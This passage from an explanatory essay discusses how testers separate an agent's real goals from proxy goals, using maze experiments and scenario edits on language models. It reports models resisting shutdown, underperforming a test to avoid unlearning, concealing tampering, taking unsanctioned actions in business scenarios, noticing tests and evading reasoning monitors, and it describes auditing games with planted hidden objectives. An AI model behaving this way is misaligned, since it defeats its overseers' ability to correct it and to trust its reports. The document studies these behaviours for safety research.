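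Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes access to distinguishing levels. They suggest that simulators, and learned models that generate whole environments, could provide a very wide range of levels. They also expect adversaries to improve as AI systems become more capable, which would make rare revealing levels easier to find or create. A program that designs levels from scratch would depend less on a human-written list of edits, but its designers would still have to make sure its levels included the kinds of change that deployment might bring.

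The search also needs a reward that is correct in the new levels. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had rewarded the character for reaching the right end of the level, because the coin was always there. In training, this reward would have given the same scores as a reward for the coin. When the search moved the coin, an agent that ran past it would still have earned full reward and had no regret, while an agent that stopped to fetch it would have had some regret. The search would have found nothing wrong with the first agent, and training on the levels it chose would have discouraged the second agent's behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they assume a reliable reward, and note that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. A designer can check the reward for a maze by reading a few lines of code. If a task's results need human judgment, people would have to decide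 what they wanted in situations they had not thought about before the search produced them.

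## Changing the scenario to separate motives in language models

Developers train a language model to continue text, then to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when software lets it act, for instance by moving through a game, sending emails or running commands. The equivalent of a level is a scenario, which consists of a prompt (the text that describes the situation and the task) and the files and tools the model can use. Testers change a scenario by rewriting a sentence, deleting a file or removing a tool, then compare the model's behavior before and after.

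### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest parallel to the maze experiments. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text grid with one symbol per square. They prompted it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The model could always see the whole grid. When parts of the grid were hidden, even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and headed into known dead ends, so it would have been hard to tell a lack of skill from a different goal.

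In the first version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch a key. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. In the second version, the researchers removed the door and left the key, so fetching it could only waste steps. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a random move in an open grid brings an agent closer to a given object about half the time, and only about 3% of the agent's moves were non-optimal. The third version provides better evidence. It had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs. An agent that cared about neither keys nor paths would do so in at most half the runs. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the result is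 unlikely to be luck. The researchers also ran matching grids without the key, but they don't report how often the agent crossed the square where the key would have been, which would have been the ideal baseline.

The agent in Keys and Chests also collected keys it couldn't use, but it had trained in levels where keys were scarce. GPT-OSS-20B isn't known to have trained on grids like these. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. Another possible explanation is the prompt's wording. It explained keys and doors, and it included a statement, marked as important, that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that gave this statement too much weight might fetch the key even if it didn't associate keys with progress.

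A tester could separate the two explanations by varying the object and the instructions independently. If the prompt described cups as opening doors and the agent fetched a cup as often as it had fetched the key, the instructions would be the more likely cause. The association would be more likely if the agent still fetched the key after the tester deleted everything about doors.

This is harder to settle than in CoinRun, because a language model's training text is too large and varied for anyone to list everything that coincided with success. But many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can search that reasoning for candidate motives.

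### Survival or an unfinished task

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a post by the research group Palisade Research, describes models that interfered with a shutdown. Survival is the most obvious possible motive, but the models may also have interfered because the shutdown would have interrupted a task, or because they did not know which instruction should come first.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda changed the scenario to separate these explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request math problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut down the machine. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. Each rate in the table comes from 1,000 runs.

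| Scenario | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The shutdown interrupts the task, and the prompt doesn't mention it | 7% |
| The prompt says a shutdown may come and tells the model to allow it | 84% |
| The prompt also gives the shutdown priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The prompt gives the shutdown priority and warns that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers, with the original instructions | 100% |

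The model complied in 7% of runs. The other 93% may not all have involved sabotaging the shutdown, because trying to submit its answers early also counted as non-compliance.

The last row separates survival from task completion most clearly, because once the task is finished, only a model that resists shutdown to keep running still has a reason to resist. With no non-compliance in 1,000 runs, the true rate in this scenario is probably below about 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

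The result with the warning about replacement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers added the warning only to a prompt that already gave the shutdown priority, and such a clear instruction might override a moderate motive to survive. Adding the warning to the prompt with 84% compliance would have been more informative, because a survival motive could have lowered that rate.

The prompt that raised compliance from 84% to 100% changed two things at once. The researchers had noticed that the model sometimes made no request because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown, so they also told it to keep requesting problems. Some of the improvement may have come from clearing up that misunderstanding.

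A commenter on the post objected to "ambiguity" as the explanation, arguing that the model recognizes that a shutdown would get in the way of its goal but gives more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter added that the same reasoning would apply to almost any goal, and that developers can't write a prompt against every harmful action it might lead to. The research team replied that resisting a shutdown that would interrupt a particular task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation that a model might acquire in training. The team thought the first was enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that this was the very reasoning to worry about. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did, but disagreed about what it suggests for more capable systems.

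Palisade later published a larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Resistance depended on the clarity and strength of the instruction to allow shutdown, and on where it appeared. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

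Unlike Google DeepMind, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. The Google DeepMind team also found that Palisade's prompts worked less well than its own in the team's version of the scenario. Instructions with much the same meaning can therefore produce different results. A tester who uses only one wording of each scenario can't separate the effect of the intended change from the effect of the phrasing, so each version needs several wordings.

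### Twelve factors at once

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models harmless business goals in fictional companies, along with access to email and sensitive information. They varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, also titled *Agentic misalignment* (2025), either feature alone could lead models to act harmfully, and models behaved ethically when both were absent. Because models also acted harmfully when they weren't threatened with replacement, avoiding it can't be the only motive.

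If misbehavior falls when researchers remove a threat from a scenario, the way they developed the scenario may also explain the drop. Suppose they write a scenario with a threat, see no misbehavior, and revise the other details until some appears. Removing the threat will then probably reduce misbehavior, because they tuned those details with the threat in place. Removing some unrelated detail might have had the same effect. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, call this problem circular analysis and point out that Lynch and colleagues openly list such adjustments.

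Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tried to reduce the problem. They also had to revise their scenarios before they saw much misbehavior, but they tested each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. They then varied 12 factors in 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They measured "unsanctioned behavior", such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

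Six factors were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent that misbehaves to achieve a goal. They included a stated goal, a conflict with the humans' goals, a threat to the AI, human oversight, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text, and instructions to avoid misaligned behavior.

In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a scenario with all 12 factors has about 7.4 million possible combinations, too many to test in full. The researchers instead drew combinations at random and fitted a logistic regression, as in the cheese mazes, with one term for each factor and a separate baseline for each pairing of model and scenario. They measured each factor's effect as an odds ratio, which was roughly 1.5 for a stated goal and also for a goal conflict. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a misbehaviour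 rate of 10% to about 14%.

Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 factors explained, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. UK AISI acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have given a different split. The individual factors are more informative. Where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased misbehavior 92% of the time. But whether misbehaving would achieve anything made little difference, although it should matter a great deal to an agent that acts to get results. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence against strongly goal-driven misbehavior. They caution that their scenarios often described conflicts over several paragraphs but mentioned the chance of success more subtly, so the models may have overlooked it.

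Even a large effect can have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, a user asked the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often failed to when there was one. In the transcripts, they often asked the user for clarification instead. This counted as unsanctioned because time was short, but checking with the user is a reasonable response to a more contentious request.

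### Checking what an edit changed

A tester who moves a coin knows exactly what has changed, but editing a language model's scenario can also change what the model thinks its user wants. This happened in one of the cases that Aditya and Gerson investigated in *Why did my model do that?*

The model DeepSeek R1 took an easy arithmetic test after reading a document stating that if it scored above 50%, its developers would not deploy it and would train it to unlearn its skill. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, compared with about 1% when low scores carried the penalty. It might have been protecting itself, or it might have thought the user wanted a low score. Its written reasoning often pointed to the second explanation, because the prompt said the purpose was to find out whether R1 could be deployed.

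In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya report that two sets of edits meant to make the user's intention clearer lowered the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. They conclude that confusion explained R1's behavior. But the first set also labeled the passage about consequences as something for models to ignore, and the second moved it to a log of changes at the end of the document. A model that cared about its future might also have scored higher if it overlooked or disregarded the threat. The second set is less open to this objection because the log included a statement that the policies still applied. Similar edits lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to 0%, but the researchers were less confident about its motive because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

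In another case, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed concerns in the email in 65% of runs, but in none when the researchers replaced the information about surveillance with something harmless. It might have disclosed them for ethical or legal reasons, or to protect investors.

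Replacing surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles had the largest effect of any single edit, lowering the disclosure rate to 35%. The researchers had the model give a reason whenever it changed the email, to check whether this edit had removed the ethical motive. The model no longer cited human rights, and it cited other ethical reasons in 26% of cases, down from 84%, so the edit mostly worked as intended. Ranking the motives by how often the model stated them in the original scenario would have given a different order, because it cited investor protection every time and legal compliance in 97% of cases.

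The model's disclosure rate also varied by recipient. It mentioned the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to investors, 29% to a reporter and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that it disclosed the surveillance mainly to protect people with money at stake. But changing the recipient changes what belongs in the email. An assistant might leave a confidential legal review out of an email to a landlord simply because the review seemed out of place there.

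Some features had little effect unless others were changed too. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosure only from 65% to 59% in the original scenario. Once the researchers had removed several other reasons to disclose, including signs that the company was misrepresenting itself, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. A tester who changed one feature at a time would have concluded that the country hardly mattered. The statistical model that Järviniemi and colleagues fitted would also represent such a pattern poorly, because it gives each factor the same effect on the odds regardless of the other factors.

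In a third case, R1 found a note explaining that someone had made an evaluation too easy, to prevent the use of AI models in autonomous weapons. When asked, R1 denied seeing anything suspicious in 46.9% of runs if the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7.4% if it came from a developer. R1's reasoning expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2% and 16.6%, which is evidence against the explanation that it trusted its own copy more. Aditya and Gerson therefore favor the explanation that R1 was motivated to stay consistent with its earlier self. R1 concealed the tampering much less often when they deleted "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note, so the motive depended partly on that sentence.

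### Awareness of being tested

Language models often recognize that these scenarios are tests. A model might have learned to behave well only when it suspects a test, and a scenario it recognizes as a test can't distinguish this from good behavior in general. Similarly, levels with the coin at the right end couldn't reveal what the CoinRun agent had learned.

Recent models show many signs of evaluation awareness. The evaluation group Apollo Research found them in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Transformer reports that Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation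 awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A simple model shows why the second finding makes the first more serious. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in a share a of runs. Then

measured rate = (1 − a) × rate when it believes the situation is real

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 41% of test scenarios, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of about 1.2%. If it suspects a test in 95% of them, they will measure only 0.1%. The model's written reasoning doesn't reveal which percentage is right, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

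Awareness can also increase misbehavior. In the shutdown scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning sometimes included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind found such speculation in 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance notice of the shutdown and in 89% of those with notice, though there were fewer of the latter. A model that takes a shutdown to be a puzzle may try to solve it, whether or not it would resist a real one. The same figures for compliant runs would help show whether the suspicion affected the model's behavior.

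Testers can allow for awareness by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Aditya and Gerson did this for the email to investors and found almost identical behavior in both groups. They also excluded runs that mentioned a test from their analysis. This is reassuring, but in the remaining runs the model may still have suspected a test without saying so. Testers can also look for signs of awareness inside the network, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Overview*, a summary of that model's system card, in about 29% of transcripts from a behavioral audit the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

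Another approach is to find out which features of a scenario make a model suspicious, as Järviniemi and colleagues did by applying their 12-factor analysis to the Claude 4.5 models' mentions of being tested. Goal conflicts and threats changed the odds of a mention by a factor of two at most, which was less than the researchers expected. Human oversight, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything, had effects of similar size. Removing the most dramatic parts of a scenario would therefore not be enough to make it convincing. If a goal conflict increases both misbehavior and suspicion, it is also unclear how much of the change in behavior comes from the conflict itself and how much from the suspicion.

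Testers can also base scenarios on real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation based on the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. According to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks should look less like tests than a scenario about an invented company in crisis. But nobody chose them to set one motive against another, and in most ordinary coding tasks a model with the wrong goal would presumably do the same work as one with the right goal.

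## What a passed test shows, and how well investigators guess

If a tester moves the coin and the agent still fetches it, it becomes more likely that the agent learned the intended goal. How much this raises the probability depends on which other goals the agent might have learned, including ones nobody thought of. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in light of evidence, gives the amount.

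### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose a tester starts with a 60% probability that an agent learned the intended goal, 30% that it learned a proxy goal on the tester's list, and 10% that it learned an unlisted proxy. An agent with the intended goal always passes the test. An agent with the listed proxy passes 5% of the time, for instance by accidentally running into the coin. An agent with the unlisted proxy passes every test.

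| What the agent learned | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Product | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 60% | 100% | 60% | 84% |
| Listed proxy | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Unlisted proxy | 10% | 100% | 10% | 14% |

The products add up to 71.5%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The pass nearly eliminates the listed proxy but makes the unlisted proxy more likely. The intended goal is still six times as likely as the unlisted proxy, because a pass was equally likely under either goal.

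Running the same test more often doesn't change that ratio. Even if the tester ruled out the listed proxy completely, the probability of the intended goal would rise only to 60/70, or about 86%. If the chance of some wrong goal were still 40% before the test, a single pass would bring that probability to 95% only if the unlisted share fell from 10% to about 1.2%.

A failure is much more informative in this example, because only the listed proxy ever fails. In practice, the tester would first have to rule out a lack of skill.

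Nobody can measure the unlisted share directly, but several studies have recorded how often people, or AI systems working for them, guess correctly.

### Forecasts for the cheese maze

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), TurnTrout, who led the maze team, invited readers to predict the team's results before they were published. TurnTrout told them that the cheese had always been in the top-right 5×5 squares during training, then asked what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere and which features of the maze would matter. Team members had recorded their own predictions during the project.

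The table compares three of the forecasts that readers posted with what the team found.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| The mouse heads for the top right but turns to cheese within about five squares. Straight-line distance to the cheese matters, and walking distance doesn't. | The mouse's chance of getting the cheese fell smoothly with distance. Walking distance clearly mattered, and the evidence for straight-line distance from the mouse was weak. |
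| Below some distance between mouse and cheese, the mouse goes to the cheese. Beyond it, the mouse goes to the corner. | The team found no such threshold. |
| The mouse is less likely to get the cheese the farther it lies from the 5×5 region. With cheese in the top-left or bottom-right corner, it wanders. | Distance from that region was the best single predictor. In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. |

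The first forecaster had already talked with the team about its results but was still mostly wrong about the kind of distance. The later experiment in mazes without walls did give some support to the idea that cheese has only a local effect, since the cheese's influence was much weaker about four squares away.

Another reader estimated the probability that each of ten distances would affect the mouse's behavior, controlling for the others. This reader was 90% confident that cheese would attract the mouse more if it was closer to the top-right square in a straight line, and 73% confident that it would if the walk to it was shorter. Peli's statistical analysis for the team supported both predictions. The reader was most confident, at 92%, that fewer steps between the cheese and the top-right square would also make the cheese more attractive. In the regression with six distances, the coefficient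 for that step count had the opposite sign from the forecast, and the team declined to interpret it.

Readers agreed much less about what kind of goal the network had. They put the probability that it planned toward a single objective, "in some reasonable sense", at anywhere from 0.5% to 80%.

As a group, the readers did fairly well. Most expected both the corner and the cheese to attract the mouse, and most expected distance to matter. But their task was easier than a tester's usually is, because TurnTrout had told them the most important fact about training. Their answers show how well people can work out the consequences of a proxy goal they already have reason to suspect, but not how often people would have suspected the corner without that fact.

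The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and it dismissed mazes that fitted neither as "exceptions". In one of these, the first maze in its numbering, the mouse settled far below the top-right region. Mini and colleagues later called this dismissal a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals were richer than those two. The regression could not have revealed this mistake because it recorded only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so a mouse that reached neither the cheese nor the corner counted the same as one that went to the corner.

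Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to claim afterwards that a result was obvious, but it doesn't stop people from explaining away a surprise. One commenter suggested that forecasters also write down what they would expect to see if an assumption were true and if it were false. A team that had done this for the assumption that "the mouse always goes to the cheese or the corner" would have had to count the exceptions as evidence against it.

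### Looking for planted goals

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, and teams that don't know what it is try to find it. The researchers know the objective, so they can score the teams' guesses. Marks and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means trying to earn reward in ways its designers didn't want, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found the objective.

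A success rate of three in four matches the opening example, where the list covers 30 of the 40 percentage points given to wrong goals. But four teams and one model make a very small sample. If each team had the same independent chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study with AI investigators in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

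The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The next table applies these rates to the opening example, assuming investigators would think of a wrong goal as often as they found a planted one.

| Who was guessing | Success rate | Unlisted share before the test | Intended goal after a pass | Unlisted proxy after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
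| Human teams in the 2025 game | 75% | 10% | 84% | 14% |
| AI investigator with its best tool | 58.0% | 17% | 77% | 22% |
| AI investigator using chat alone | 35.5% | 26% | 69% | 30% |

This result carries over only roughly to tests for proxy goals. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might guess better. But the investigators knew there was something to find, and some of the planted behaviors, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary answers. A proxy goal that matches the intended goal in every familiar situation would be harder to notice.

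A list of suspicions can also make an investigator worse. Petri, an automated auditing tool, turns short instructions into long conversations with the target. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with 106 default instructions, many about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and gave the investigator summaries of the results. The investigator's success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. With the summaries, it found models that deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often, and half of them used those questions to ask about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

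Investigators also missed behaviors even when they had the evidence. One model became increasingly enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators took it for sycophancy, a familiar problem, much as the maze team had explained its odd mazes in terms of two familiar goals. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that investigators can easily check a hypothesis but struggle to come up with the right one.

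The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged over the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of target and 22.2% with the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting a behavior can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. It examines small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule for choosing cars. Those models had learned to answer only yes or no, and one gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models with a gentler method. One tool for reading a model's internal values tended to get better at revealing the rule as the model's general abilities recovered. A success rate from an auditing game therefore depends partly on how the organizers trained the target, whereas real proxy goals arise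 without anyone training them into an agent on purpose.

### From evidence to the right explanation

A tester can also list the right goal, run the right test and still draw the wrong conclusion. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues studied this with simulated gene networks in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026). Seven language models each had to find a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, by changing genes and observing the effects. The researchers knew every network completely, so they could work out which experiments would distinguish the true fault from the other candidates.

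Where such experiments existed, the models ran at least one before giving a diagnosis in 91% of sessions. They diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. In one case, a model ran three experiments that all gave evidence against the fault it suspected, then gave that fault as its diagnosis 14 experiments later.

To find out where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers gave all seven models the same records of past experiments and asked them to choose between two rival explanations. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when the records included what each explanation predicted for each experiment, but 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. When two explanations predicted nearly the same outcome, the models often picked the one slightly closer to the result instead of concluding that the experiment couldn't distinguish between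 them.

The investigators in this study were AIs diagnosing gene networks, so the percentages don't carry over to people testing agents. But the study supports writing down how an agent with each candidate goal would behave in each setting before running any tests, as in the CoinRun table with the movable coin and the permeable wall. A tester who skips this step may count a pass with the coin at the end of the level as evidence that the agent's goal is the coin.

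In 108 sessions, the models never correctly diagnosed a fault in a component they hadn't tested. But they could often repair a network without identifying the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty but identified the fault in only 55% of them. Developers who retrain an agent until it passes could likewise remove the symptom without learning its cause.

### What seven students thought to check

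Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, asked people to write their own checks for an agent that plays Tug-of-War. In this game, two players buy buildings that produce troops, which march along two lanes toward the opponent's bases. The agent chooses what to buy by predicting how the game would continue after each option. Each check is a rule that these predictions should follow, and a program searches them for violations.

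The method can reveal flaws that a score doesn't show. The agent won 80% to 90% of its Tug-of-War games against certain opponents, and its developers tried the method on one game it had lost. In that test, 26,540 of the agent's 103,520 predicted steps showed the enemy's top base regaining more than a trivial amount of health, although bases can never regain health in Tug-of-War.

Seven graduate students then had up to two hours with the tool, including a 30-minute tutorial. They had taken a course on reinforcement learning but didn't know the game. They wrote 126 rules, of which 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that would usually be true, and 16 rested on a mistake about the game. A violation of one of those 16 would have been a false alarm.

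Lam and colleagues sorted the other 110 rules into 15 types, and the average student covered 6.7 types. Students who wrote more rules didn't always cover more types. One wrote 41 usable rules that concentrated on a few features, while another wrote only 13 but covered ten types. About two-thirds of the usable rules were original rather than adapted from examples, and the researchers hadn't thought of some of them.

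The counts also allow a rough estimate of how many types the students had left to discover. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of types that appeared only once by the total number of rules:

chance that the next rule is of a new type ≈ 3 / 110 ≈ 2.7%

This low estimate covers only what similar students would think of next. If none of them would think to check some feature, a flaw involving that feature could remain and the estimate would still be low. The estimate may be too low even for similar students, because some students wrote variations on their own earlier rules.

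The students were checking the agent's predictions about the game, which have right answers, rather than its goals. No rulebook defines the possible goals, so covering them is probably harder.

### Goals that a test can't reach

Some proxy goals go undetected because no investigator thought to list them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI systems found solutions that surprised the researchers who built or studied them. These anecdotes show that even an expert's list can be incomplete, but they can't show how often experts guess wrong, because they were chosen for being surprising.

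Other goals go undetected because the tester can't build or score a setting that would distinguish them from the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an agent trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. The agent might learn to predict the engineer's labels instead. To tell the two apart, a tester needs code with flaws that the engineer would miss. The tester can secretly plant such flaws, but only ones that a person can devise. The tester can't score the agent on subtler flaws because nobody knows the correct answer.

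The tools used in a test can also limit it. One of the students wanted to check whether the agent's predictions stayed consistent when both the players and the lanes were swapped, but the program could apply only one swap at a time. The method also works only for agents whose predictions people can read.

Even a perfect list wouldn't remove all doubt, because an agent's behavior depends on both its goal and its model of the world. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that many combinations of the two lead to the same behavior. A mouse that walks to the corner might want to be there, or it might want cheese and believe that cheese is always there. Arghal and colleagues list the assumptions under which experiments on behavior could identify a goal in principle. These include that the agent pursues its goal optimally, that it carries the goal over perfectly to new environments, and that the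 observer can design those environments. The cheese-maze network doesn't fit the first two assumptions, since it sometimes went to neither of its apparent targets.

A verdict also applies only to the network tested. In the opening example, suppose that each training seed independently has a 60% chance of producing the intended goal. A pass then raises the probability to 84% for the tested network but leaves it at 60% for a network trained from another seed. If all seeds produced the same goal, the pass would raise the probability to 84% for both. The color experiments, in which one agent out of 512 had a preference that no other shared, suggest that real cases fall between these two. The same problem arises whenever developers continue training a model after testing it.

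### When test levels enter training

If an agent fails the test levels, its developers will want to add them to its training. This usually improves the agent but weakens the test. An agent trained on levels with the coin in the middle has been rewarded for fetching coins there, so it will probably pass the test whichever goal it learned.

In the opening example, suppose the developers add the test levels to training, and no agent learns the listed proxy any more. Of the 30% that would have learned it, two-thirds now learn the intended goal. The rest learn a compound goal that also fits the new levels, like the maze agents that seemed to head for the top-right area and then take any cheese nearby. An agent now has an 80% chance of having learned the intended goal and a 20% chance of having learned an unlisted proxy, and every agent passes the test.

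Retraining was worthwhile because it raised the probability that the agent had the intended goal from 60% to 80%. Passing the test afterward gives no further evidence, since all the agents would have passed. The developers therefore remain 80% sure of this agent's goal, whereas they would have been 84% sure if an agent had passed the original test without having seen its levels.

New levels of the same kind don't make the test informative again, because an agent that trained with the coin in a thousand different places will probably fetch it from new places too. To get new evidence, the tester has to change something that training didn't vary, and choosing what to change again requires a guess.

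Auditing games are similarly hard to reuse, because a human team can't play the same game again once it knows the planted objective. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their 56 models, and at least some of their reported results include those models, so the tools' success rates may be slightly too high.

### What the ambiguity result proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) gives the strongest theoretical statement of the problem. Its lemma on goal misgeneralization builds on goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals have the same best policies throughout training. A second goal diverges substantially from the intended one if, in some possible distribution, every policy that is best for the second goal performs very badly on the intended one.

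The lemma says that if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a goal that diverges substantially from it, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The argument has three steps:

1. Take an agent that always follows a best policy for the other goal.
2. In training, that policy is also best for the intended goal, because the two sets of best policies are the same. The reward therefore can't distinguish this agent from one with the intended goal.
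3. In the distribution where the goals diverge, the agent competently pursues the other goal and does very badly by the intended one.

The lemma assumes that training could produce any agent that acts optimally in the training distributions. This leaves out everything that makes some goals easier to learn than others. A real network might learn to seek the coin nearly every time because the coin is easy to see, and the lemma would then show only that another outcome is possible. The "may" in its conclusion has no probability attached, so a reader can't use the lemma to choose between 10% and 0.001% for the unlisted share.

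The definition of ambiguity is also strict. Real agents are rarely optimal, and two goals with slightly different best policies don't count as ambiguous, even though training might barely distinguish between them. So the lemma doesn't strictly cover the cheese-maze agent trained with a 5×5 region, because going to the corner square and staying there wasn't optimal in training.

The lemma is about training, but the same reasoning applies to a test. If a goal has the same best policies as the intended goal in every training and test level, no result in those levels can distinguish the two. Adding levels shrinks the set of such goals, and the lemma leaves open whether the set can become empty. As long as a badly divergent goal remains in the set, a perfect record can't rule that goal out.

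### Ways to shrink the unlisted share

Asking more people could help. If each person thought of 45% of the possibilities, as the average student did with the 15 types of rule, two people would together cover about 70% and seven would cover 98%. This assumes that each person's oversights are independent of the others', but the seven students came from one university and had the same tutorial, and nearly a quarter of their usable rules concerned a single type, mistaken predictions of a win or loss. Outsiders with other backgrounds would probably add more than extra members of the same team, but they would need to know enough about the training to guess well, as TurnTrout's readers did.

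Looking inside the network can reveal something nobody suspected from behavior. For the cheese maze, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to a direction to move. These directions led to the cheese when it was in its training region, but often led to the top right when it was elsewhere. A tester who saw this might suspect that the corner was a proxy goal before testing with moved cheese.

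But people have to recognize what they see, and they often look for what they already suspect. Mini and colleagues found the channels that track the cheese's location partly by checking which ones responded when it moved. In AuditBench, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of target, made little difference on a second type, and slightly lowered it on the two types trained more strongly against confessing. For the model that faked programming solutions, one tool surfaced features related to the format of programming contests, but the investigators still asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

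Automated search relies less on guesses about a particular goal. The three best tools in AuditBench had a second model write many varied prompts for the target, and they raised success from 35.5% to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Most of the gain came from targets that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. For the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. The range of a search also has to include the revealing change. In the maze experiments, when an agent's generator never moved the cheese, only edits that could move it helped. The score also has to be right in the unusual situations the search finds.

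Wider training can change the goals themselves. When developers vary a feature in training, a proxy that had earned as much reward as the intended goal may start to earn less. This can remove proxies that nobody has named, if the variation happens to separate them from the intended goal and training is thorough enough to act on the difference. Here, too, people decide what varies. But a feature that they vary in training is no longer much use as a test. If the developers of a CoinRun agent keep the coin's color fixed in training, they can change it later and learn something from a pass, but nothing in training will have discouraged the agent from pursuing the color.
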